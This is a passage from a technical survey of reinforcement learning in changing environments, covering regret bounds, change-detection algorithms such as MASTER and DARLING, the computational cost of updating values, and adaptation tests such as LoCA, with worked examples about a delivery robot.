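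1. The agent picks two candidate models and finds the pair where their transition probabilities differ most.
2. It tries to reach that pair with the best route under each remaining candidate in turn, for two episodes each, until it has enough samples.
3. It removes whichever of the two models makes the observed outcomes less likely.
4. When one model is left, it follows that model's best policy for all remaining episodes.

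Over K episodes of H steps, the regret is at most on the order of

HM² log(MK)/λ⁴

up to further logarithms, where λ is the smallest ℓ1 distance between two models at the pair where they differ most. (Mutti and Tamar write H for the number of episodes and T for their length.) One factor of M comes from the M−1 tests and the other from trying every candidate's route during each test. The log K appears because the robot keeps its choice for the rest of the run, so the chance of a wrong choice has to fall to about 1/K. The λ⁴ looks improvable, since the simple test at the loading bay needs only on the order of 1/λ² samples.

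Suppose the robot uses that simple test and, if it knows the building, can reach any pair in five steps on average. For a run of 100 million episodes, it needs 440 visits per test instead of 98. The four tests take about 16,000 episodes, including detours, and lose at most 160,000 points of reward. Without the models, the usual regret bound, H√(SAK), is about 3.2 million. For a run of a million episodes, the tests lose at most about 130,000 points, and the bound without the models is about 320,000. Knowing the models therefore helps more in longer runs.

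Mutti and Tamar also prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to M. Jiang's example of a gate in a long wall shows why. The gate can be in any of M places, which gives M models. Any two of these models differ completely at two known places, but each failed attempt excludes only one model.

The formal lower bound is of order HM log(K)/λ, but it only holds for K up to a fixed limit. The proof multiplies the number of episodes needed to find the model by a loss of log(K)/√K per episode, and for a fixed λ this product eventually shrinks as K grows. So I think the theorem is better evidence for the factor of M than for the growth with log K.

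If the models can be arbitrarily similar, Mutti and Tamar cite an earlier lower bound of order √(DMK), where D is the diameter. Reaching an average loss of ε per episode then takes on the order of DM/ε² episodes, which matches the M/ε² found by Lattimore and colleagues apart from the factor D.

Some lists of models allow a faster search:

- If the models form clusters that the agent can tell apart, it can find the right cluster first and then the right model within it. For C clusters of at most G models, C² + G² replaces M². With 100 models in 5 clusters of 20, that is 425 instead of 10,000.
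- If some easily reached pair always splits the remaining models into two sizable groups, the agent can search as in a game of twenty questions. When each answer leaves at most 60% of the candidates, nine questions are enough for 100 models.
- A few policies may gather the necessary data whichever model is correct. Mutti and Tamar compare this to lighting a torch before crossing dark terrain. The number of such policies then replaces M².

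The gate meets none of these conditions in a useful way, because the robot must try each place in the wall separately. Weather would be a better case for the robot, since one look at the entrance floor could rule out half of its models.

### Similar environments without a list of models

Often an agent has no list of models and knows only that its environments resemble each other. Malik, Li and Ravikumar prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that this resemblance can be no help at all. They scale rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1. In their hard example, all environments have the same deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ by only about 1/H per step. One policy is optimal from the starting state in every environment, and each environment is easy to solve separately. The agent can even sample any state-action pair.

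Yet finding a single policy whose average value over the environments is within ¼ of the best linear policy's takes on the order of

min{A^H, 2^d}

samples, where d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair. With ten actions, ten steps and at least 34 features, that is 10 billion. The environments are trees with a separate branch for every sequence of actions. A difference of 1/H in reward is small at any one step, but over H steps it can add up to the whole reward, which is enough to hide the shared policy among A^H branches. This doesn't contradict the N/ε² bound, because N is itself on the order of A^H in such a tree.

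If training in advance is to make an agent much faster at solving each new environment, the training itself may require exponentially many samples.

Malik and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state and the transitions are deterministic and the same in every environment. The agent can then choose actions one at a time by averaging the value each action leads to across sampled environments. If the shared policy is nearly optimal only from the starting state, these averages can be misleading. A state may have a high value in every environment but require different actions in each, so that no single policy can achieve the average value.

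### Drift along a few directions

The changes in a continuously drifting environment may follow a simple pattern, even though the environment has no finite list of models. For example, a storm makes many of the robot's floors slippery at once. In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Dam describes the change in all transition probabilities from one step to the next as a sum of k patterns plus occasional shocks. Each pattern has a fixed set of affected state-action pairs, a fixed way of moving probability between next states, and a strength that varies over time. If the storm is the only cause of drift, k is 1, even though the robot's model contains 100,000 probabilities.

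Dam's algorithm, SVUCRL, estimates these patterns from recent changes in its own model, forecasts their strengths and plans optimistically. Its regret bound over T steps, ignoring logarithms and planning errors, is

√(SAT) + DS√(AT) + D√(kT) + DS√(AB) + DφB + L(Bʳ + DB)

where D is the diameter, B and Bʳ are the variation budgets for transitions and rewards, φ is the share of B that comes from shocks, and L is the longest time for which the algorithm keeps the same policy. Dam describes this as a √T rate and argues that the T^(2/3) lower bound of Mao and colleagues does not apply, because it allows drift without any structure.

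A small example, which I worked out myself, puts this argument in doubt. It uses the hard environment of Mao and colleagues with only two actions. The agent again earns 1 per step only in the good state, which it leaves with probability 0.25. In the bad state, one action returns it to the good state with probability 0.25 + x and the other with probability 0.25. At regular intervals, a coin toss decides which action is better until the next toss.

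A switch raises one action's probability by x and lowers the other's by x. Every change in the environment is therefore a multiple of the same pattern, so the theorem covers this drift with k = 1 and no shocks.

Suppose a run lasts a million steps, with a coin toss every 10,000 steps and x = 0.005. Each switch moves a distribution by 2x = 0.01 in ℓ1 distance, so 100 switches use a budget of at most 1. Telling the actions apart takes about 0.25 × 0.75/x² = 7,500 tries, but the agent spends only about 5,000 steps in the bad state between tosses. Even at the end of an interval, the best possible guess about which action is better is wrong about a third of the time. As a result, the agent loses at least about 1,700 points over the run.

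For a run of a billion steps, the same budget allows a toss every million steps with x = 0.0005. The agent is again wrong at least a third of the time, and the loss is about 170,000. The loss is a hundred times as large for a run a thousand times as long, so it grows as T^(2/3). At a √T rate, it would grow only 32-fold.

So some term of Dam's bound must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). The table shows each term's size in the example, where S, A, D and B are constants.

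| Term | Size in the example |
|---|---|
| √(SAT), DS√(AT) and D√(kT) | Order √T |
| DS√(AB) | Constant |
| DφB | Zero, since there are no shocks |
| L(Bʳ + DB) | About 4L |

Only the last term can do so, and only if L is at least on the order of T^(2/3). But SVUCRL lets the user limit how long it keeps a policy, and the paper's appendix considers a limit of √T. Every term would then be of order √T or smaller, which the example rules out. Without a limit, the algorithm may keep one policy for a large part of the run. If L is half of T, the last term alone is about 2T, which is more than the agent could lose.

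SVUCRL averages all past samples of a pair, however old. The proof appears to go wrong by assuming that the current probabilities always lie within the margin of error around that average. In the example, the estimates for both actions approach 0.25 + x/2, halfway between the two true values. The margin shrinks as 1/√T, but the distance from the estimates to the true values shrinks only as 1/T^(1/3), so in a long enough run the true probabilities end up outside the margin.

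Knowing the direction of drift could still reduce the factor of N. If every slip in the building is evidence about the same storm, the robot has to track one number instead of 1,000 distributions. Replacing N with k = 1 in the window calculation lowers the error floor by a factor of ten and lets the robot tolerate drift 1,000 times as fast. This is a rough estimate that assumes the robot already knows the pattern. But it matches the example, where even full knowledge of the pattern does not remove the cube root, because the agent still has to find out which way the last toss went.

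### What forecasts add

The coin tosses in the example are impossible to predict, but when an environment changes with a steady trend, the agent can correct old samples for the trend instead of discarding them. Suppose the probability of some outcome is close to one half and rises by one millionth with every try. Without this correction, the average of the last W tries has noise of about 0.5/√W and lags behind the true probability by W/2 millionths. The total error is smallest, at 0.009, when W is about 6,300.

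If the robot fits a straight line to its data instead, the lag disappears, but the noise at the latest point doubles. The robot can then use a much longer window. With 100,000 tries, during which the probability rises by 0.1, the error is about 0.003. More data reduce the error further for as long as the trend lasts, so steady drift alone does not keep the error above some minimum. If the trend reverses, though, the fitted line continues in the old direction, and a long window makes it slow to correct.

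SVUCRL uses forecasts of this kind, but its theory doesn't show that they help. Dam bounds the error of the next-step forecast by the full change in the transition probabilities during that step, plus several other terms. An agent that knew the current probabilities and predicted no change would have an error equal to that change alone.

In *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-Stationary Environments*, Fei, Yang and colleagues do prove a benefit, but in an easier setting. The transition probabilities are unknown but fixed, and only the rewards change. After acting, the agent sees the current reward of every action in every state, so it doesn't have to explore to discover a change.

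Their first algorithm, POWER, shifts its policy towards actions with high estimated values after every episode and restarts at intervals. The second, POWER++, adds a forecast. Before each episode, it makes a provisional update, evaluates the resulting policy as if the last episode's rewards were about to repeat, and uses those values to choose the policy it actually follows. The parts of the two regret bounds that come from changing rewards are, for moderate amounts of change,

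(H²T)^(2/3) P^(1/3) without the forecast, and

H^(2/3) (TEP)^(1/3) with it.

P is the total change in the best policy from one episode to the next, and E is the total squared change in the algorithm's estimated action values.

Squaring makes E small when the estimates change gradually. Suppose the robot runs for 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and its estimates for each step change by 0.01 per episode. Then E is 10,000 × 10 × 0.01² = 10, and the forecast reduces this part of the bound by a factor of 100. E would be much larger if the rewards jumped back and forth. E also includes changes that come from the agent's own learning, so slowly changing rewards don't guarantee a small E.

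Both bounds also include a term for exploring the unknown transitions, √(H³S²AT), which the forecast doesn't reduce. For the robot's 100,000 steps, this term is about 3 million, far more than the 100,000 points the robot could earn. The term falls below the total reward available only after more than 100 million steps. Fei and colleagues' tuning of POWER++ also requires knowing P and E, or upper limits on them, before the run begins.

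## What if the agent is not told when or how much the environment has changed?

Most of the methods so far require, in advance, a number that describes the change, such as a variation budget, a count of jumps or a bound on the bias of old data. A robot in a real building rarely has such a number, so it has to detect changes from its own experience, and some changes are much easier to detect than others.

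Suppose the robot's best route earns 6 points per episode. If someone locks a door on that route, the robot's reward falls at once. But if someone unlocks the door to a shortcut that would earn 8 points, the robot keeps earning 6 because it stopped trying that door long ago. It can miss out on 2 points per episode indefinitely without observing anything unusual.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, make this precise by splitting the regret in two. An optimistic agent always has an estimate of the best reward available. The first part of the regret is this estimate minus the reward the agent receives, and the second is the true best reward minus the estimate. The agent can compute only the first part, and the unlocked shortcut affects only the second.

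### Changes that lower the reward

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a restart rule that uses only the agent's rewards. The agent first measures how many episodes it needs to learn the environment and uses that number as its window. It then forecasts what it would earn over the rest of the run if it continued at its current reward, and compares that with what it would earn if it spent one window learning and then received its best past reward from then on.

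Suppose the robot earned 100 points in its learning window, 400 in its best window and 200 in the latest one. With ten windows left, continuing would earn 10 × 200 = 2,000 points and restarting would earn 100 + 9 × 400 = 3,700, so the robot restarts. It would continue if fewer than 1.5 windows were left.

On the two-path task of Mao and colleagues, this rule triggered restarts only after the abrupt changes. Combined with partial restarts, it earned nearly twice as much reward as scheduled full restarts. The rule requires the length of the run but not a variation budget, which partial restarts do require. The rule would never find the unlocked shortcut, though, because it always favors continuing over restarting while the latest window is as good as the best one.

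An agent can also test whether its transitions have changed. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, add a Bayesian detector to an optimistic learner. They also prove a lower bound on the delay before any detector notices a change. If the detector raises a false alarm with probability at most δ and has plenty of data from before the change, it needs on average at least about

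log(1/δ) / KL

observations afterwards, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. For the waxed loading bay, KL is 0.23, so with δ = 1% the robot needs about 20 tries. If waxing had moved each probability by a tenth as much, it would need about 1,600. These all have to be tries of the changed action, and a robot that has stopped using that action collects none.

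The regret bound of Alami and colleagues has a term for detection, which grows with the number of changes divided by the KL divergence of the smallest change. One tiny change can therefore make the bound too large to be useful, even if missing that change would barely increase the agent's regret.

### Changes that are not worth detecting

*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) shows that a learner can safely ignore such changes in a simpler problem. The learner estimates the average of a stream of noisy numbers, and that average jumps at unknown times. Its loss at each step is the squared error of its estimate. It sees a new number at every step whatever it does, so it never has to explore.

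A missed change can make the next one harder to find. Suppose a success rate is 0.5 for 400 tries, 0.6 for the next 400, and then 0.55. If the learner misses the first change, its average over the first 800 tries is 0.55, so comparing new results with that average won't reveal the second change.

The algorithm compares the averages before and after every possible split since its last restart. It raises an alarm only if the difference is large compared with the noise. In this example, with a 5% allowance for false alarms, the threshold after 800 tries is about seven standard errors, and the first jump is only 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a jump of this size would take about 3,000 tries before it and 3,000 after. Until then the learner mixes old and new data, but its error stays small because the jump is small.

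Gafni and colleagues prove that the total loss grows at most in proportion to the number of constant periods times log T, whatever the size or spacing of the jumps. A learner told exactly when the jumps happen would not do much better. Within a period, its average of n observations has a squared error proportional to 1/n, and these errors add up in proportion to the logarithm of the period's length. For ten equal periods in a million steps, that logarithm is 11.5, while log T is 13.8. When observations are free, not knowing the times therefore increases the loss by little more than a constant factor.

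### How often to check

The robot has to pay for its observations. Suppose each check of the locked door costs c points, and the robot checks once every m episodes during a run of K episodes. A better option appears L times, is worth Δ more points per episode, and takes n checks to notice. The checks cost cK/m in total. Each delay lasts up to nm episodes, so the delays cost up to LΔnm. The total is

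cK/m + LΔnm

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(cK/(LΔn)), and the loss is then 2√(cΔn × LK).

Suppose the shortcut opens five times in 100,000 episodes, a failed check loses 1 point, using the open shortcut gains 2 points per episode, and one try is enough to tell whether it is open. The best interval between checks is 100 episodes, which loses 1,000 points to checks and up to 1,000 to delays. Checking ten times as often, or a tenth as often, raises the maximum total loss to about 10,100. If the shortcut could open at any of 100 doors, the robot needs 100 checks to try them all. The best interval is then 10 episodes, and the maximum loss rises to 20,000.

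Even with noisy rewards, the loss stays bounded as the improvement Δ shrinks. If an option gives c less reward than the current one, it must improve by c + Δ to beat it by Δ. When rewards vary by about 1 point, noticing this change takes about n = 1/(c+Δ)² checks. The product cΔn is then at most ¼, so the loss for a single alternative is at most √(LK), whatever the size of the change.

The difficulty is that the best interval depends on L and Δ, and the robot knows neither.

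### MASTER checks at many time scales

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, avoids choosing a single interval. It takes an optimistic learner designed for fixed environments and runs many copies of it:

1. It divides the run into blocks and starts one copy that lasts for the whole block.
2. At regular points it tosses coins to decide whether to start fresh copies of shorter lengths. The shortest copy running chooses the actions, while the others pause.
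3. If a short copy earns clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, something must have improved, and MASTER restarts.
4. If the rewards since the start of the block fall clearly below the optimistic estimates, something has got worse, and MASTER also restarts.

A fresh copy has no record that the door was locked, so it tries the door again. Copies that run briefly can find large improvements quickly, and copies that run longer can find smaller ones.

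The coin tosses limit the added regret. In a block of 1,024 episodes, MASTER starts on average two copies of length 256, four of length 64 and 32 of length 1. A learner's regret grows as the square root of its running time, so these groups add 2 × 16, 4 × 8 and 32 × 1 units of regret. Each product is 32, the same as the regret of the copy that runs for the whole block. The ten shorter lengths therefore multiply the regret by about eleven, a factor that grows with the logarithm of the block length.

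If L is now the number of periods between jumps and B the variation budget, Wei and Luo give a regret over K episodes of order

min{√(LK), B^(1/3) K^(2/3) + √K}

leaving out logarithms and the size of the environment. The agent needs to know neither L nor B. The first rate matches that of an agent that restarts exactly at every jump, and it is lower than the L^(1/3)K^(2/3) of a fixed window.

The better of the two rates depends on how the environment changes. The table gives both for a million episodes.

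| Change | √(LK) | B^(1/3) K^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jumps of 0.3 | 10,000 | 31,000 |
| 100 jumps of 0.001 | 10,000 | 4,600 |
| Steady drift of 0.000001 per episode | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The rate based on the number of jumps is lower when each jump is larger than about √(L/K), or 0.01 for 100 jumps. This is roughly the smallest change an agent can detect before the next one arrives. Mao and colleagues use jumps of this size in their hard environment, where the two rates are equal. Under steady drift, every episode counts as a jump, so the rate based on the number of jumps guarantees nothing.

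Without episodes, the agent also needs an upper limit on the diameter of the environment. If its guess is too low, MASTER may restart in an environment that has barely changed. An agent that knows L can recognise the mistake from the number of restarts. If the agent knows none of the three quantities, the regret bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4). Over a million steps, this term is about 32,000, ten times √(LT) for L = 10. Chen and Luo adapted MASTER to tasks with a goal, where a separate difficulty prevents it from achieving the optimal regret.

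### Can the tests fire in practice?

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated how long a run has to be before MASTER can detect anything. Its tests compare averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so no difference can exceed 1. In a run of T rounds, the threshold for detecting an improvement is at least

54 (log₂T + 1) log(T) / √T

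and the threshold for detecting a drop is a third of that. At 100,000 rounds, the thresholds are about 35 and 12. The first falls below 1 only at 1.24 billion rounds. By the same formula, the test for a drop could fire from about 80 million.

These are best cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose, even a bandit with two actions needs at least 143 billion rounds. The regret bound also exceeds the largest possible loss until T is about 4 × 10¹⁴.

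Gerogiannis and colleagues then tested MASTER on bandits with five actions over 100,000 rounds, averaging over 4,000 runs. It declared no changes in any setting, and its regret was similar to that of a standard learner restarted at random 5% of the time. Methods with standard change detectors did better. When ten changes altered the rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, one such method declared 8.3 changes on average. When the new best action led by only 0.005 to 0.05, the same method declared only 1.2 changes on average but still had lower regret than MASTER. This fits the finding that small changes are often not worth detecting.

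Detectors without forced checks often did even better. With only five actions, the learner's ordinary exploration may be enough to detect changes, which is less likely in a building with 1,000 state-action pairs.

The zero detections follow from the constants in MASTER's proof. Other experiments in this field succeeded with such constants made hundreds of times smaller, so these results are stronger evidence against the published thresholds than against the idea of running copies at several scales.

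The same three authors raise a more basic objection in a later paper, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026). MASTER's proof assumes that a coin toss keeps its original probability, given that the current block is still running. They argue that this is wrong because the tosses affect when the block ends, and they doubt that the proof can be fixed easily. This objection may be too strong. Whether a block is still running depends only on copies that started earlier, so it should not affect the next toss. Another condition in the proof involves the estimate made right after the toss, but moving that condition back by one round might repair the proof.

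### DARLING checks the environment directly

In DARLING, a standard learner controls most episodes. At regular intervals, the agent spends an episode choosing actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes.

DARLING keeps one record of rewards and one for each possible next state, for every combination of state, action and step. The robot, with ten-step episodes, would have 10,000 combinations and about a million records. A detector tests each record for a shift in its average. If it finds one, DARLING erases all the records and restarts the learner.

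The agent doesn't have to know the number of changes. DARLING starts with a low rate of checking and raises it in proportion to √k, where k − 1 is the number of restarts so far. The regret in each period has the same parts as the calculation for the locked door, namely the delay and the random episodes, plus the cost of relearning. Over K episodes with L periods, the total is of order

√(H³SA × LK)

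up to logarithms. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order by hiding a new good combination of state, action and step in each period. The periods in this proof have equal lengths, so even an agent that knows exactly when the changes occur cannot beat the bound.

For an average loss of ε per episode, the formula gives L × H³SA/ε² episodes. For the robot at ε = 0.5, that is 4 million episodes per period, the same number as for learning a new building whose transition probabilities depend on the step.

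The upper bound requires the changes to be far enough apart for the agent to collect enough samples before and after each one. It also requires that an agent acting at random have at least some minimum probability p of being in any given state at any step, wherever it starts. The robot cannot meet the second condition, because after one step it can only be next door. Taken literally, this condition fails at the first step of any environment with more than one state, because the agent can only be where it started.

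Even if the robot met the conditions, the theorem's rate of checking would be very low. In a run of a million episodes, it starts with one random episode in about 3,800, or some 260 over the run. If the robot were equally likely to be anywhere, each random episode would sample a given combination with probability 0.001, so most combinations would get no samples. Collecting 100 samples of each at the theorem's starting rate would take a run of about 3 trillion episodes. That is far fewer than the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes that Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate for MASTER in tabular MDPs, but just as impractical. A change that affects many combinations would be easier to find.

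Known features can reduce the number of checks. If d features describe all rewards and transitions, the agent needs to check only d suitable pairs at each step, so d replaces N. The agent must first identify those pairs and be able to reach them often.

The experiments covered ten environments, five of them with features, over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned the most reward in every setting with abrupt changes and did well under gradual drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the environments without features.

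Some of this advantage may come from the strong standard learner that DARLING uses, rather than from detection. In an environment with 1,000 combinations, the theorem's starting rate gives only about 30 random episodes in the whole run, too few to find hundreds of changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues report that almost all of these environments violate the conditions of their theorems.

### What the agent loses by not knowing

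The table compares the guarantees for agents that learn in episodes, without logarithms and lower-order terms.

| Method | Order of regret over K episodes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | (H⁵SAB)^(1/3) K^(2/3) | The budget B |
| MASTER | √(H⁵SA × LK) or (H⁷SAB)^(1/3) K^(2/3), whichever is smaller | A learner that tolerates slight drift; the proof is in dispute |
| DARLING | √(H³SA × LK) | The length of the run, well-separated jumps, and states that random actions reach often |

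If the agent would relearn everything after each change anyway, not knowing when the changes happen increases these bounds by only logarithmic factors. Those factors and the constants in the bounds still determine whether the robot detects a change within its lifetime.

Not being told about a change hurts an agent much more if it is meant to keep its old data. An alarm at one door proves that something has changed there, but the other 999 pairs may have changed too. Checking them all can take as many samples as relearning the whole building, as in the search for separable shifts. Without that check, the robot needs a bound on the change from some other source, and Cheung and Lyu's example of the two routes illustrates why.

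## What besides samples slows adaptation?

Suppose someone tells the robot that a lift in its building now stops at the fourth floor instead of the third. The robot needs no samples to learn about this change, but it still has to work out how the change affects its other choices, and the building can change again in the meantime. If the robot stores its knowledge in a neural network instead of a table, learning about the lift may also damage what it knows about other places.

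### Computing the consequences of a change

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, study how much computation an agent needs to adapt to a small change in its environment. Their agent has already solved an MDP with episodes of H steps. An adversary then makes a long series of changes and tells the agent about each one. Every change moves probability from one next state to another at a single state-action pair. After each change, the agent has to estimate the best possible total reward from the starting state. It doesn't have to write out a new policy, since one change can alter the best action almost everywhere.

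They prove that, averaged over the series, each change takes time on the order of

(SAH)^(1−o(1))

unless a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. This is almost proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and step, of which the robot has 10,000.

Suppose a robot can board any of 1,000 carts. Each cart has its own list of 10 out of 20 stops and takes the robot to one of them at random. Five of the 20 stops have rewards. When a sixth stop gets a reward, only the outcome at that stop changes, but every cart that serves the stop becomes more valuable. If the robot keeps a count of rewarded stops for each cart, it has to spend time updating about 500 counts.

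The proof connects this to a standard problem called maximum inner product. We have n lists of type B and n of type C, all drawn from a small set of items. Either some C list fits entirely inside some B list, or every B list has at most a tiny overlap with every C list, and we have to find out which. The obvious method compares all n² pairs.

Papadimitriou and Peng turn the B lists into carts and use each C list in turn as the set of rewarded stops. Because the lists are short, replacing one C list with the next takes few changes. After each replacement, the value from the starting state shows whether some cart serves every rewarded stop. An agent that handled each change in much less than n steps would therefore solve the whole problem in much less than n² steps.

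If the B lists are much longer than the C lists, even a perfect cart rarely reaches a reward, so the construction lets the robot ride again after it lands at an unrewarded stop. With lists of ten and five stops, the robot gets two rides, and a cart that serves all five rewarded stops reaches one with probability 1 − ½² = ¾. In general, the best total reward is at least H/4 if a perfect cart exists and at most H/100 if not, so even a rough estimate of the value shows whether one exists.

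### The conjecture behind the bound is false

The theorem also depends on the assumption that no algorithm can solve maximum inner product in much less than n² steps, and SETH was the reason to believe this. SETH is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most k variables each. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. For k = 3, an algorithm from 1985 takes only about 1.62ⁿ, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. SETH states that this advantage disappears as k grows, so no base below 2 works for every k.

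In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Their algorithms solve k-SAT, for every fixed k, in

2^O(n log log n/√log n)

steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, although very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, it reaches n/2 only when n is 2²⁵⁶. But the theorem of Papadimitriou and Peng holds only "unless SETH is false", so it no longer rules out fast updates.

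The refutation doesn't provide a fast way to update values either. The reductions go from k-SAT to maximum inner product and then to reinforcement learning, so a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't give one for the later problems. Chukhin (2026) makes this point in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* about a closely related problem, orthogonal vectors. That problem is to decide whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture that this takes nearly n² steps is still open.

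The step from maximum inner product to reinforcement learning doesn't use SETH, so the bound would hold again if someone showed that maximum inner product is hard under a conjecture that still stands. Brunner and colleagues recommend an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and show that many other lower bounds survive under it with a small loss. That hypothesis is too weak to restore this bound. It rules out k-SAT algorithms whose exponent is n^0.99, for example, but solving maximum inner product in n^1.9 steps would only reduce the k-SAT exponent from n to 0.95n, which the hypothesis allows.

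For the robot, the bound would hardly matter even if SETH were true. Recalculating every value from scratch takes about S²AH = 1 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. Computing time becomes the main obstacle when there are so many states that no agent could store a table of values. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that agents with approximate value functions face a similar obstacle.

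### Why a new action is easier to absorb

If the environment changes only by gaining new actions, an agent can keep its values up to date with little computation. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that takes time on the order of H⁵/ε³ per new action, averaged over any sequence of additions and ignoring logarithmic factors. This time doesn't depend on the number of states, and the result doesn't assume SETH.

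1. The agent takes about H³/ε² samples of the new action. Its estimate of where the action leads then includes at most that many next states, however large the environment is.
2. It recalculates the values that the new action affects, working backwards from later steps to earlier ones.
3. A state passes its new value on to earlier states only once that value has risen by at least ε/(4H) since the last time. The agent ignores smaller improvements.

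This works because adding an option never lowers a value. No value exceeds H, so each state passes on an increase at most 4H²/ε times, or 800 times for the robot. In the cart example, the stops both gain and lose rewards, so values can rise and fall any number of times. A corridor that closes every evening and reopens every morning can force the same recalculations every day.

For the robot, H⁵/ε³ is 800,000 operations, about as many as it needs to plan again from scratch. The method saves computation in larger buildings, since the formula still gives 800,000 operations for a building with a million locations. The agent also has to tolerate some error. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that keeping the error below about 1/T over T additions takes nearly T steps per addition, but this lower bound also assumes SETH.

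### Training while the environment moves

Most theory measures drift per sample or per episode, which treats the environment as fixed while the agent computes. Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023) measure it in wall-clock time in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If the robot makes an attempt every second, it observes ten positions of the box and can predict the next one well, but it has time for only one update between attempts. If it makes attempts at seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10, it has time for three updates between attempts. Its policy then comes closer to the best one for the predicted position, but it has to predict further ahead from only four observations.

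Lee and colleagues' regret bound for tabular environments has one term for the loss from unfinished training, which shrinks exponentially with training time, and another for the loss from an outdated model, which grows. Suppose a policy starts 4 points below the best, each second of training halves that shortfall, and each second of delay adds 0.25 points of loss because the environment has changed. The total loss is 2.25 points after one second, 1.25 after three or four, and about 2 after eight. The best training time is about 3.5 seconds. If the environment changes twice as fast, the best time is only one second shorter, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate of change. Lee and colleagues find the same logarithmic relationship for environments whose total change grows in proportion to the time between attempts.

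Training time also adds to the error bound from the window calculation. Suppose a fleet of robots collects 1,000 samples per second while the building drifts at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sample, about the fastest rate that allows an error of 0.5. If training takes an hour, the building drifts for the time it takes to collect another 3.6 million samples before the fleet can use the policy, which raises the error bound by about 0.07.

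Lee and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated swimmer, cheetah and hopper. They multiplied the reward for moving forward by a factor that changed over time, so the agent sometimes had to reverse direction. Their method, ProST-G, forecasts this factor and trains on the predicted environment. They compared it with a similar model-based method that makes no forecast and with three model-free methods. When the factor followed a sine wave, ProST-G had the highest average return in 12 of 15 combinations of body and speed. When the factor followed one of two real data series, ProST-G had the highest return in only two of six combinations of body and series. Both series changed less overall than the slowest sine wave, so forecasting may have been less useful. Even so, on one of them the cheetah's return was 84 with ProST-G, compared with −41 with the model-based method.

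A separate test at a fixed environment speed compared five settings for the amount of training between interactions, from 38 to 190 updates. Performance was best at 152. The optimum depends on the computer as well as the environment, because faster hardware fits more updates into the same delay.

### Neural networks that have the data but do not adapt

A table has a separate entry for each state-action pair, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for many states, so correcting one prediction can change others. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which shows how this sharing affects adaptation.

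The environment has two goals on opposite sides. The agent first learns the task with a reward of 4 at goal 1 and 2 at goal 2, so from most places it should go to goal 1. The experimenters then reduce the reward at goal 1 to 1 and confine the agent to a small zone around that goal while it trains. Finally, they put the agent back in the middle. By then it has seen everything that changed, and its old data about the rest are still correct. An agent that uses this information fully should head for goal 2 at once. The test score is the number of training steps lost before the agent reliably does so.

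| Method in a small grid | Steps lost |
|---|---|
| Model, with all values recalculated at every step | 0 |
| Model, with one value updated at every step | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), which uses no model | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, which uses no model | 39,520 |

Van Seijen and colleagues found that the first method adapted just as quickly when they made it learn ten times as slowly or expanded its state space fivefold with irrelevant information. Methods with accurate models but poor planning did adapt more slowly (second row).

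How far ahead an agent's model predicts also matters. In another experiment, van Seijen and colleagues compared agents whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead. The agent with the one-step model lost 1,680 steps, compared with 24,870 for the two-step model and 34,770 for the five-step model. A prediction several steps ahead depends on what the agent does in between, so the multi-step models had learned where the old policy leads.

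MuZero, a neural-network agent that had set records on Atari games, was tested the same way on a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. With its best settings, it lost 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns without a model. MuZero still needed thousands of samples to find a policy that its existing data already supported.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test pass or fail in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible reward from starting points all over the environment while still training only near goal 1. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model from images, on a task where a simulated arm had to reach one of two targets. Both agents learned the original task but failed the test after the change.

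The cause was how the agents used stored data. Both keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train their networks on random samples from it. When the buffer kept everything, old rewards from goal 1 mixed with new ones, and DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward there. Wan and colleagues then cleared the buffer when the environment changed, which an agent could do only if it were told about the change. DreamerV2 now predicted the reward at goal 1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what a network learned before.

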